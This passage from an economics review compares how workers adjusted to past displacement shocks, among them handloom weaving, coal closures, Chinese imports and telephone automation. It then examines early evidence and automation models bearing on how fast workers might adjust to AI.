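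There is little sign that Germany's slower decline reduced the loss for each displaced worker. Displaced German workers lose about 60 per cent of their expected income, and British miners lose 59 per cent of their expected earnings if those missing from the records are counted as earning nothing. The two figures measure different things, so they are close partly by chance. The German estimate counts benefits as income, which makes the loss smaller, but it compares displaced workers with people in unusually safe coal jobs, which makes the loss larger.

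A slower closure mainly reduces the number of workers displaced. By 2017 the average German coal worker was 46, so many would retire before a distant closing date. Haywood and colleagues estimate that closing the industry immediately would cost its workers €4.15 billion in total, compared with €1.45 billion if it closed in 2038. Closing in 2030 would cost about a third more than closing in 2038. The saving comes from older workers retiring, and it requires employers to stop recruiting young people into jobs that will disappear.

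Slow closure might also help because fewer people would be looking for work at the same time, but the German model cannot test this because it assumes that the closure does not affect job opportunities in other industries. British evidence suggests that the number of people looking at once does matter. Miners who lost their jobs around the 1984 strike suffered larger losses than those who left several years earlier or later. But unemployment was also high across Britain in the mid-1980s, so the rush of closures may not be the reason.

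The village of Aylesham in Kent was as dependent on its pit as Grimethorpe in Yorkshire or Maerdy in South Wales, and all three pits closed between 1987 and 1993. In 2021, 76 per cent of Aylesham's working-age residents had jobs, compared with 65 per cent in Grimethorpe and 53 per cent in Maerdy. Fothergill and colleagues think Aylesham recovered because Kent had only four collieries, so neighbouring towns still had jobs. In the larger coalfields, neighbouring towns were losing their pits too. Three villages are a small sample, and Maerdy is unusually remote.

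Early retirement, a central part of the German plan, takes former coal workers out of the labour force, much as incapacity benefits did in Britain, but gives them more security. As an alternative, Haywood and colleagues simulated wage insurance, in which the state tops up the pay of coal workers who move to other industries. For a 2030 closure, wage insurance removed more than 90 per cent of the workers' losses at a cost of about €615 million, compared with the roughly €5 billion Germany planned to spend on supporting workers under the 2038 exit. The largest losses in the model, about €337,000 each, fall on workers aged 31 to 49, who are too young for early retirement.

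## How far the four episodes carry over to AI

Three of the four episodes each displaced workers from a particular group that made up at most about 4 per cent of national employment. AI could displace a far larger share, so anyone who uses an adjustment speed from these episodes may be applying it to a larger shock.

| | Handloom weaving | British wages | Chinese imports (US) | British coal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
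| Share of national employment hit | 4% | All workers | Just under 1% of working-age people | About 1% |
| When the shock arrived | 1820–1850 | 1780–1840 | 1991–2010 | Mostly 1985–1994 |
| Where | Lancashire and western Scotland | Nationwide | Towns making goods that China exported | Pit towns and villages |
| Who moved | Mainly the young | No displaced group to follow | Factory workers, often to other exposed industries; newcomers took most new local jobs | Some miners, to lower-paid work; many others stopped working |
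| What recovered, and when | Older weavers' pay never did | Wages kept pace with output after about 1840 | Local jobs by 2019, but not the original workers' earnings | Official unemployment by 2023, but not the employment rate; miners' pay was still 20% down after 15 years |

Weavers, American factory workers and miners recovered later than the statistics for their trade or town did, if they recovered at all. Young people and newcomers did much of the adjusting. The British wage lag concerns a national average, so it isn't evidence for or against this.

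The episodes offer mixed evidence on whether slower change is easier on workers. Coal jobs disappeared much faster than weaving jobs, yet weavers who kept weaving probably lost a larger share of their pay than miners who found other work. Nothing stopped weavers' pay from falling, whereas miners could claim incapacity benefits, so miners adjusted more by leaving work.

An average of the speeds in these episodes would mean little, because they measure job changes in one case, earnings in another and local employment in a third. Somewhere between 2.5 and 9.4 per cent of established weavers left their trade each year. The pay gap of British miners who found work closed by 5 per cent a year, and the employment gap in trade-hit American towns closed by about 4 per cent a year. These rates imply half-lives of 7 to 28 years.

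### Why some transitions take a generation

How fast displaced workers find new jobs also depends on what work is growing and whether they can do it. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares two periods in which new technology raised American demand for certain occupations. Electricity and assembly lines raised demand for occupations in manufacturing after 1900, and information and communication technology raised demand for scientists, managers and instructors after 1980.

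They scored each occupation by the industries its workers were in at the start of the period. For the first period, the score was the share of workers in manufacturing. For the second, it reflected how much the workers' industries spent on ICT. They then used census data on men aged 16 to 64 to see whether occupations with higher scores grew faster over the next four decades. The table shows the effect of a score one standard deviation higher.

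| | Manufacturing, 1900–1940 | ICT, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra employment growth over the period | About 21% | About 13% |
| When employment responded | By 1920 | After 2000 |
| Relative pay | Little change before 1930 | Rose in the 1980s, faded after 2000 |
| Response of workers under 30, compared with older workers | 21% larger | 124% larger |

(The early pay figures are for manufacturing as a whole, because the census did not ask about income before 1940.)

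Pay in ICT occupations rose long before employment did, which suggests that employers wanted workers they couldn't find. If employers had simply been slow to adopt computers, pay and employment would both have risen slowly.

Men aged 30 and over hardly moved into ICT occupations. But after 1900, older men moved into manufacturing occupations almost as readily as younger ones, even though many had to leave the countryside to do so. Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skill specificity, which is how much the skills needed in the growing occupations differ from those used elsewhere.

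To measure this, they divided each occupation into manual, routine and cognitive tasks and calculated the distance between pairs of occupations:

distance = Σ *x*ᵥ ln(*x*ᵥ / *y*ᵥ),

where *x*ᵥ and *y*ᵥ are the shares of task type *v* in the two occupations. Take an invented job that is 20 per cent manual, 30 per cent routine and 50 per cent cognitive. Its distance from a job with shares of 30, 30 and 40 per cent is 0.03. Its distance from a job with shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent is 0.59.

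Occupations that gained from ICT tended to be far from the rest of the economy, while those that gained from the manufacturing innovations were no further away than average. The more distant ICT occupations also had weaker employment growth and stronger pay growth, as one would expect if outsiders found them hard to enter. The evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because the employment result is significant only at the 10 per cent level and Adão and colleagues had to rank the tasks of 1900 using late-twentieth-century data.

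In their model, the young respond so much because older workers can't. If few experienced workers can move into a growing occupation, its pay stays high for longer, and more young people train for it. The adjustment then takes as long as one generation takes to replace another. The model reproduces the ICT transition when older workers don't move at all, and people already working when the transition began can then expect to miss half of the shift during their lifetimes. If a 1 per cent rise in relative pay raised the relative supply of existing workers by 3 per cent, they would miss only a quarter, and the welfare loss from slow adjustment would be about a third smaller.

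Adão and colleagues chose the responsiveness of older workers to fit each period, so the good fit does not prove that skills caused the difference. They acknowledge that task distance may not explain the whole difference. But the main rival explanations each fail on at least one point. Cheaper schooling in the early 1900s, for example, could explain why young people entered manufacturing, but not why men over 30 did too.

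### Telephone operators

If skill specificity matters, people should adjust quickly when similar work is growing nearby. American telephone operators are a good test, because a machine replaced most of a town's operators in a few minutes. In 1920 operators made up about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women. Over the next two decades the telephone company AT&T introduced dial telephones, which let callers connect their own calls. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that did not. After a switch, the number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

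Women who reached working age after the switch seem to have found other jobs. For every 100 young women in work, there were 1.5 fewer telephone operators, but 0.8 more restaurant workers and 0.5 more typists and secretaries. The share of young women in work did not measurably change, but the 95 per cent margin of error is wide enough to include the loss of every operator job without replacement. The growth in restaurant and secretarial jobs is better evidence that employment held up. Restaurants paid less than the telephone exchange, however, and the youngest women were the most likely to end up working in them.

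The women who already worked as operators did less well. Most changed their surname on marriage, which normally makes them impossible to trace from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had posted online to link about 27,000 operators across a decade. They compared these women with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

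Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those whose city had not, and 4 points less likely to be working at all. Among women who had been over 25, the gap in employment was about 7 points. Those still in work were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less. That figure uses the typical pay for each occupation, so it leaves out any loss from starting at the bottom of a new occupation. Very few had moved to other jobs at the telephone company or to private switchboards.

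Conditions were unusually favourable when telephone companies automated operators' work. Office work was expanding, and turnover among operators was already high, at up to 40 per cent a year. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which Feigenbaum and Gross take as a sign that employers found new uses for the available women. Where demand for young women's labour was weak, in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, the job losses seem to have outweighed the new openings.

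Each town switched to dial telephones suddenly, but towns switched at different times over several decades. Dial telephones made up 32 per cent of AT&T's network in 1930 and 60 per cent in 1940, and the last exchanges did not switch until 1978. Most of the national economy was therefore unaffected when a displaced operator looked for work. Older operators still ended up worse off, so it is hard to attribute the slow recovery of weavers and miners entirely to the isolation of their towns.

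### A broader shock to better-placed workers

Many of the people whose work AI can do are in a stronger position than miners were. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) built an index of how well workers in 356 occupations could cope with losing their jobs. Occupations more exposed to AI tend to score higher. Unlike a miner in Grimethorpe, a software developer in a large city can apply to hundreds of employers without moving house.

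Some workers, however, are both exposed and poorly placed to adapt. They are more common in smaller metropolitan areas and college towns, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's analysis site that draws on the same research. The index also describes workers one occupation at a time. Savings and transferable skills help a person compete for a vacancy but do not increase the number of vacancies.

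AI's potential reach is much wider than that of the power loom or Chinese imports. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues that language models could assist about 19 per cent of American workers with at least half their tasks. This estimate measures technical feasibility and does not predict job losses. But if a quarter of those workers lost their jobs, they would make up a larger share of national employment than the handloom weavers did.

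AI may also reduce hiring in the jobs that displaced workers would normally move to. In the American data that Korinek and colleagues use, 72 per cent of unemployed sales and office workers who find a job move into cognitive work, as do 90 per cent of managers and professionals. Suppose both groups find jobs at a rate of 50 per cent a year, and AI then halves hiring across all cognitive occupations. If people keep searching as before, the rate falls to 32 per cent for sales and office workers and 27.5 per cent for managers and professionals. The time until half have found work rises from 1.4 years to 2.2 years for the first group and 2.5 years for the second. Managers and professionals are better educated, but their rate falls further because they depend more on cognitive jobs.

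When people search elsewhere, task distance becomes important. *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change*, a 2025 research summary by Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, suggests that adjustment could be quick because people can use language models with the skills they already have, but that more advanced applications might demand rare skills, which would make it slow. Both possibilities concern people who work with AI. For a claims clerk who has lost their job, the relevant distance is between their old tasks and the work employers still need people to do. If that work is nursing or electrical work, the distance is large even if AI is easy to use.

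Speed may matter even more than breadth. Power looms took about 30 years to go from making a tenth of British cotton cloth to making nearly all of it. If 2 per cent of a workforce retires and is replaced by new entrants each year, 45 per cent turns over in 30 years, but only about 10 per cent in five. If AI displaced people over five years, retirement and new entrants choosing other occupations could absorb little of the shock, and existing workers would have to make most of the moves. Existing workers adjusted slowly in weaving, coal, American manufacturing and telephone exchanges. The evidence on how they adjusted is therefore a better guide to a fast AI transition than the rates at which whole occupations shrank.

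### What has happened to exposed workers so far

AI has not yet caused visible mass displacement, but fewer young people are getting jobs in occupations exposed to it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment at the firms in the data rose by about 6 per cent, while employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent.

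Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had left that age group by June 2026, so the figures mostly compare one set of entrants with the next. They resemble the early stage of cohort replacement and are weak evidence of how fast a displaced 45-year-old would find work. Some workers may have been displaced as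 well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hyman and others with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California.

Base pay has hardly adjusted, unlike in handloom weaving, where pay collapsed while the number of weavers held up. If pay stays rigid, weaker demand mainly hurts people who can't get hired. Some young people have found less exposed work, but too few to offset the fall in more exposed jobs. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2 per cent, while employment in every older group grew.

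It is uncertain how much of this AI has caused. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, young people's employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts this gap to 9 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. A general slump in graduate hiring could explain the reduction, but so could AI, if it is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn at university. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and do not appear where they mainly use it to help them work, which is evidence that AI is a cause.

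Danish data suggest that firms' adoption of AI does not alone explain the fall in employment among junior workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

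This is stronger evidence than the American study provides on whether a firm's own use of chatbots reduces its hiring, but it can't detect effects shared by firms that use chatbots and firms that don't. An advertising agency that has never used AI may stop recruiting because its clients now write their own copy, or because it expects to need fewer people soon. Local comparisons of Chinese import competition had the same limitation. The records also stop in December 2024, so they cover early chatbots but not the more capable systems that followed.

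Chatbot users in Denmark were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Most of them probably switched because they had found something better, so their gains are a poor guide to what would happen to people whose jobs disappeared.

### Whether retraining speeds up the move

In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied Americans who were already looking for work. They used records of 1.9 million periods of government-funded training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act between 2012 and 2024, and compared trainees with similar people who had received only job-search help. For workers from highly AI-exposed occupations, the benefit of training rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–2024. Most of the gain came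 from moving into less exposed work.

An earlier version, by Lahey, Hyman and colleagues (2025), found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29 per cent less than those who chose more general training. It also found that the benefits of training came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were shortest of staff. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the results may not apply to laid-off lawyers or programmers, because the trainees were mostly displaced workers on lower incomes.

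*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a more pessimistic assessment of the same programme. Using more than 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023, it finds that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation and that many returned to their old field. Participants' pay rose, but possibly only because it had been unusually low when they enrolled.

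The two results conflict less than they appear to. The Google DeepMind paper measures how routine a job is, so an office worker who left AI-exposed work by retraining as a machine operator might not count as a success. Hyman and colleagues' earnings estimate is the more convincing of the two because their comparison with other jobseekers removes much of the ordinary recovery in pay after a job loss. But it describes training when employers were competing for staff. If AI displaced many office workers at once, they would be retraining for the same less exposed occupations, and each would probably gain less.

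## Automation models fitted to past displacement

To estimate the losses from slow adjustment, economists need a figure for how fast displaced workers move. Three recent models of automation use rates based on past labour-market data. Economists used all three to study whether workers would be better off if automation came more slowly, but the rates range from 1.8 per cent a year to more than 100 per cent.

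### Lehr and Restrepo: leaving the island

Lehr and Restrepo divide the economy into "islands", each standing for a kind of job or product. On a disrupted island, a machine or a foreign supplier can now do the work, and does it more cheaply each year. Workers there can earn no more than it costs to replace them. If a clerk earns £30,000 and a machine can do the same work for £24,000, the clerk's pay falls to £24,000, then falls again when the machine gets cheaper. Pay on the other islands rises, because cheaper inputs make the work there more valuable.

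Workers leave a disrupted island at a constant reallocation rate, *a*, and earn the full wage elsewhere from the first day. Nobody is unemployed. After *t* years the average pay of the original workers is

e^(−*at*) × (pay on the disrupted island) + (1 − e^(−*at*)) × (pay elsewhere).

A large lasting loss among the original workers therefore implies that few have left, which is how Lehr and Restrepo infer *a*.

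The data on the automation of routine jobs come from a 2016 study by Guido Matias Cortes, which followed American households from 1976 to 2007. Clerical, sales, production and transport jobs made up 37.5 per cent of US employment in 1985. By 2007, pay in these occupations had fallen about 23 per cent behind pay in other work. The people who had held the jobs in 1985 were 16 per cent behind similar workers, so they bore about 70 per cent of the fall.

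If 70 per cent of them had simply stayed put for 21 years, the exit rate would be 1.7 per cent a year. Lehr and Restrepo arrive at 2.7 per cent because in their model automation hit only about three-quarters of routine jobs. The average for an occupation mixes these jobs with untouched ones, and so understates how far pay fell where the machines arrived. In the jobs that automation did hit, pay fell about 40 per cent behind (measured in logarithms). A loss of 16 per cent across all routine workers works out at about 21 per cent for those who began in these jobs. That means 21/40 of them, or 53 per cent, must still have been there after 21 years:

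−ln(0.53) / 21 = 3.0 per cent a year,

which is close to the 2.7 per cent from the full calibration.

They fit the rate for Chinese imports to the lasting earnings losses of exposed American factory workers and get 1.8 per cent. They match only the total loss up to 2007, but the model also reproduces the losses in each earlier year, which gives some support for a constant rate, at least over 16 years.

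The evidence is thinner for Colombia, which cut its average effective tariff (tariffs plus surcharges and other barriers) by 45 percentage points between 1990 and 1992. Lehr and Restrepo had no data that followed Colombian workers, so they relied on a finding by Pinelopi Goldberg and Nina Pavcnik. When an industry's tariff fell by 10 points, its pay fell by about 1 per cent relative to what similar workers earned in other industries. If workers could move freely between industries, similar workers would earn the same in all of them and the tariff cut would have left no such gap. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, an exit rate of 3 per cent a year produces a gap of the size Goldberg and Pavcnik found.

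| | Routine jobs (US) | Chinese imports (US) | Trade reform (Colombia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workforce on disrupted islands | 28% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Exit rate per year | 2.7% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Exit rate plus 2% turnover | 4.7% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Half-life from exit alone | 26 years | 39 years | 23 years |
| Half-life with turnover | 15 years | 18 years | 14 years |
| Welfare of disrupted workers | −1 to −3% | −10 to −12% | −10 to −12% |
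| Welfare of everyone else | +8% | +0.6% | +2.4% |

(The welfare rows give the permanent change in spending that would matter as much to people as the disruption does.)

### What generational turnover adds

The 2 per cent in the third row represents cohort replacement, which greatly shortens the half-lives. In the Chinese case, cohort replacement accounts for more than half of the rate at which workers leave the disrupted jobs.

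Turnover also makes the welfare losses look smaller. Lehr and Restrepo treat a worker and their successors as one family whose members care about later generations as much as about themselves. When a machinist's daughter starts her career in a hospital, her higher pay offsets part of his loss. The table therefore shows losses to families, which are smaller than the losses to the displaced workers themselves.

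Routine workers lose much less than the other two groups, even though they leave at a similar rate. This is mainly because routine automation raises pay in other work by 11 per cent, so workers who leave end up much better off than before. Chinese imports raise pay in other work by only about 1 per cent.

### Why Colombia would have needed 20 per cent

Lehr and Restrepo use the model to work out how fast a government that gives everyone's wellbeing equal weight should let the new technology or the imports in. Leaving out a similar term for other workers, their formula for the best tax at any date is

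tax = (disrupted workers' total pay / spending on the new technology) × (extra value of a pound to them) × (fall in their pay, in per cent, when use of the technology rises by 1 per cent).

The exit rate matters mainly because it affects the total pay of disrupted workers. A tariff supports wages only for people who still work in the protected industry. At Colombia's estimated exit rate of 3 per cent, plus turnover, 78 per cent of the original workforce would remain after five years and 61 per cent after ten, so keeping part of the tariff would have helped most of them. At an exit rate of 20 per cent, the figures would be 33 and 11 per cent, and a long delay in removing the tariff would have kept goods more expensive for the whole country while helping only a few workers.

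That is why the actual reform looks about right only with a rate of about 20 per cent, nearly seven times the estimate. Even this calculation favours the reformers, because it assumes that families can borrow and can share the risk of being stuck. If families live from one pay packet to the next, the model implies higher tariffs for longer.

The 20 per cent figure does not account for the Colombian government's reason for hurrying. It had planned a gradual opening, but sped it up because it feared that firms would not believe in a slow reform and that opponents would stop it halfway. That worry could justify a fast reform even if workers are slow to move. The benefit of going slower was also modest. In the model, a gradual reform reduces disrupted workers' loss of 10 to 12 per cent by one or two percentage points, and leaves everyone else 0.1 to 0.2 per cent worse off.

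### Taxing automation and slowing it

For routine jobs, the best policy in the model is a tax on automation that starts at 7 to 16 per cent, depending on how well families can save and share risk. When they can do both most easily, the tax falls from 7 per cent to 2.5 per cent by 2010. Where workers can save, the tax starts high enough to prevent any automation for about five years, which gives them time to build up savings and leave.

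This policy raises the welfare of disrupted workers by two to four percentage points and lowers that of others by one or two. Because the others outnumber them by more than two to one, the gains and losses nearly cancel in a simple average. The case for the tax depends on a pound being worth more to someone whose pay has fallen sharply.

In the model, taxing a technology is better for welfare than slowing its progress. When Lehr and Restrepo halved the speed at which the technology improves, welfare fell by 0.42 per cent in the case of routine jobs and 0.05 per cent in the case of Chinese imports. Like a tax, slower progress protects wages, but the economy goes without the cheaper production and the government collects no revenue to share out. The model therefore supports taxing the technology's use early on, but not delaying its arrival.

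The weakest assumption is probably that everyone leaves at the same rate. Among the routine occupations, the share of the pay fall that the original workers bore ranged from 18 per cent in sales to 96 per cent in transport and handling. Lehr and Restrepo used the average because these estimates are noisy, but the estimates suggest that salespeople left their occupation far more easily than warehouse workers did. The model also assumes that a worker's chance of leaving is the same whether a thousand others or ten million are trying to leave. Lehr and Restrepo say such congestion is an important reason for gradual change, but they leave it out of their estimates.

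### Beraja and Zorzi: moving without savings

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, workers lose nothing in the move itself. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi 2024, in print 2025) adds delays and losses. Chances to change occupation arrive at random. A worker who takes one is first unemployed for an average of about 16 weeks, with benefits worth 40 per cent of their old pay. The first time they change occupation, they also permanently lose 18 per cent of their productivity, and therefore of their pay, because some of their skills are useless in the new job. Workers also cannot borrow.

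Automation is too fast in this model because displaced workers cannot borrow. A displaced worker's income drops at first and partly recovers later. With a loan she could spread the loss over her life, but without one she has to cut her spending when her income is lowest. The firm that automates her job weighs costs and profits over time at the market interest rate, and does not consider that the pay cut comes when she can least afford it. Delaying automation moves some of her income from later years to earlier ones, when it is worth more to her.

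Beraja and Zorzi's argument for slowing automation therefore does not depend on wanting to redistribute. They weight people's gains so that shifting income between groups does not count as a gain, and they still find that slowing automation improves welfare.

### Why the target is 10 per cent

Beraja and Zorzi set how often workers get a chance to move so that 10 per cent change occupation each year before automation begins. That is roughly the gross rate of occupational mobility in the United States in 1980, according to Gueorgui Kambourov and Iourii Manovskii.

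A gross target suits this model because its workers change occupation for personal reasons, such as tiring of office work or following a partner to another town, as well as for money. Before automation, both kinds of occupation pay the same and equal numbers of workers move in each direction. To match the target, workers must get a chance to move about every 2.7 years and take slightly more than a quarter of those chances.

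Automation then opens a pay gap between occupations, and a larger share of moves go to the better-paid ones. The size of that increase depends on a separate number, the responsiveness of workers to pay. Beraja and Zorzi chose it so that a 10 per cent pay rise in one occupation eventually increases its workforce by about 10 per cent. The 10 per cent mobility rate therefore measures how often people move in normal times, not how quickly displaced workers leave automated occupations.

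The resulting net movement is slow. In the model, the share of Americans in routine occupations falls from 56 per cent in 1980 to 39 per cent forty years later, close to the actual figure of about 41 per cent. That is an average decline of

ln(56/39) / 40 = 0.9 per cent a year,

and young people choosing other careers account for part of it. One model thus contains a mobility rate of 10 per cent and an annual shift out of routine work of under 1 per cent.

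### Small gains, and a larger number in an early draft

Without a tax, automation in the published model gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. The best policy taxes automation, which delays the halfway point to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to about 7 per cent over a decade and disappears by year 25. Under this policy, workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of their spending, while workers in other occupations lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent. Overall welfare rises by 0.20 per cent.

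In their first draft, from June 2022, Beraja and Zorzi estimated the gain at about 4 per cent, or 6 per cent for a government that also wanted to redistribute. People still quote the 4 per cent figure, but Beraja and Zorzi had already lowered it to 0.20 per cent in their February 2023 draft.

Beraja and Zorzi changed how they modelled the cost of automation, which probably explains much of the difference. In the first draft, firms paid more if they invested quickly, and automation became cheaper as more of it accumulated. In the later versions, the cost falls along a path they chose to match American pay data. The log pay gap between automated and other occupations eventually reaches 0.45, so automated work pays about 36 per cent less, and half of the gap opens within 15 years. They report that slowing automation is worth more when the gap opens faster than it did in the data.

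The published model also changes how profits reach workers. Firms borrow to pay for automation and keep their dividends steady, so workers don't lose dividend income during the years of heavy investment. If dividends had dropped in those years, more workers would have run out of savings and the gain from delay would have been larger. The published figure is the better one to use because it comes from a model in which the pay gap opens at the observed speed.

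A test in the published paper seems to show that mobility hardly affects the policy's total gain. When Beraja and Zorzi lower the mobility target from 10 to 7.2 per cent a year, automated workers gain more from the policy (0.93 per cent), other workers lose more, and the total stays at 0.20 per cent. Lower mobility leaves displaced workers poorer throughout, but it barely changes how their income is spread over time, and the efficiency gain comes only from that timing.

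In each test, Beraja and Zorzi reset the model's other numbers so that pay gaps still open as they did after 1980. They therefore show only that mobility matters little for one measure of welfare when automation goes at its historical pace. The result is weak evidence about a faster shock, and the measure, by design, doesn't count the fact that less mobile workers end up worse off.

The government could compensate workers whose jobs are automated instead of using a tax to delay automation. Making them as well off as the tax does would cost about $19,000 per worker in present value, or $1.1 trillion in total. That is about 40 times the present value of what Congress budgeted in 2022 for its programme for workers displaced by trade.

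### Levy Yeyati: a queue for new work

In both models, the rate at which workers get chances to leave does not depend on how many others are leaving. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, drops that assumption. Displaced workers in his model need instructors, course places, credentials and counselling, which governments and firms can expand only slowly. When displacement speeds up, a queue forms and each worker takes longer to get through it.

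AI eventually takes over 35 per cent of all work in the model, whatever the speed. Firms have already adopted a tenth of it at the start, and the rest follows an S-shaped path:

displacement per year = 0.35 × *κ* × *s* × (1 − *s*),

where *s* is the share of eventual adoption reached so far and *κ* is the speed. Displacement peaks when adoption is half complete. At *κ* = 0.3, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, and at the peak 2.6 per cent of the workforce lose their work each year. At *κ* = 1, it takes 4.4 years and the peak is 8.75 per cent. The total number of people displaced is the same in both cases, at 31.5 per cent of the workforce.

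The number of people who successfully move to new work each year is

*M* = *Z* × (1 − e^(−1.26 *U* / *Z*)).

*U* is the number of people in the queue, and *Z* is capacity, the most people the system can place in a year. The 1.26 is the rate at which workers would get through the system if there were no queue. Levy Yeyati calculated it from American records of government-funded training, combining how fast displaced workers finished their courses with the share who had a job about six months later. When the queue is short, *M* is close to 1.26 × *U*, so doubling the queue doubles the number placed. As the queue grows long, *M* approaches *Z*.

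Each worker's rate is *M* / *U*, which falls as the queue grows. The figures below use his main scenario, in which capacity equals the slower path's peak displacement of 2.625 per cent of the workforce a year.

| Queue (% of workforce) | Placed per year (% of workforce) | Each worker's rate per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | – | 1.26 | 10 months |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.00 | 1 year |
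| 5% | 2.4% | 0.48 | 2 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 0.26 | 4 years |

(The waits assume that the queue stays the same length and nobody gives up.)

If 2.625 per cent of the workforce can move into new jobs each year, finding new jobs for 31.5 per cent would take at least 12 years. Adoption that is mostly complete within 4.4 years would therefore leave many displaced workers waiting for work.

### Who gives up

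Workers in the queue can leave the labour force instead. Each occasionally gets the chance to take early retirement, disability benefits or other support, and accepts if it is worth more than staying. Staying is less attractive when the queue is longer or when many retrained workers enter the same occupations at once, which temporarily lowers pay there.

Levy Yeyati assumes that 8 per cent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good on the slower path, a figure he estimated from the January 2024 survey of displaced American workers. When adoption takes 4.4 years, the share rises to 26 per cent. These permanent exits increase from about 2.5 to 8.2 per cent of the whole workforce, even though the final amount of automation is the same.

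He used evidence from the 2007–09 recession and its aftermath to decide how readily people give up looking for work. Ten extra weeks of unemployment benefit lowered the monthly chance that a long-term unemployed American would stop looking from 9.3 to 8.8 per cent. He then assumed that a quarter of those who stop do so lastingly. Varying that share between 15 and 35 per cent barely changes his cost estimates, because he refits the model to the 8 per cent benchmark each time.

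Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains forward, so it can still be worthwhile. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster path raises welfare only if the rest of the transition makes labour at least 7.2 per cent more productive, and raises market output only if that gain reaches 12 per cent. The welfare threshold is lower because he values the time of people who have stopped working at 58 per cent of what they would have earned. The OECD scenarios he cites imply gains of 4 to 9 per cent over ten years.

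He also finds that employers would automate too fast. Displacing a worker at the peak of the slower path costs society 2.5 years of average earnings. About half of this is the worker's own loss, and the rest falls on other people in the queue, who wait longer. Displacing the same worker five years later would cost those people only about a third as much, but the firm pays none of this cost, so it has no reason to wait.

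### Is there really a fixed capacity?

Nobody has measured *Z*, as Levy Yeyati acknowledges, and he treats it as a scenario. The figure of 2.625 per cent would be about 4.5 million Americans a year, whereas the main federal training programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. Most displaced workers find jobs without a formal course, so capacity is far above the number of training places. It depends at least as much on vacancies, which no agency controls, as on training places.

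His results for other capacities show how much rides on the number.

| Capacity (% of workforce per year) | Productivity gain needed to raise welfare | To raise market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

Doubling capacity from its level in the main scenario more than halves the extra harm from fast adoption. Cutting capacity has less effect, and below a certain point the extra harm shrinks again because so many people leave the labour force even when adoption is slow. At half the main scenario's capacity, 24 per cent of displaced workers leave the labour force when adoption is slow and 45 per cent when it is fast.

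The exact form of the equation matters less. Using another common formula that also levels off at *Z* raises the welfare threshold from 7.2 to 7.4 per cent in the main scenario, though the increase is larger when capacity is ample, from 3.4 to 4.7 per cent. If capacity grows by 5 per cent a year, the threshold falls to 6.5 per cent.

Steady growth of 5 per cent a year tests only a small expansion, however, adding about a quarter to capacity during a 4.4-year transition. Colleges and employers might expand much faster if millions of people were looking for places, and the model does not allow for this. But to keep pace with displacement on the faster path, they would need to more than triple capacity by the time displacement peaks, after 2.2 years.

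The model also applies the 8 per cent benchmark, which comes from workers who lost jobs in an ordinary labour market, to a decade and a half of heavy displacement. If the system was less crowded during the survey than it would be on the slower path, more than 8 per cent would give up even on that path. Levy Yeyati refitted the model under different assumptions about how crowded the system had been. The welfare threshold moved only between 7.1 and 7.9 per cent, but the output threshold ranged from 8.4 to 12.1 per cent.

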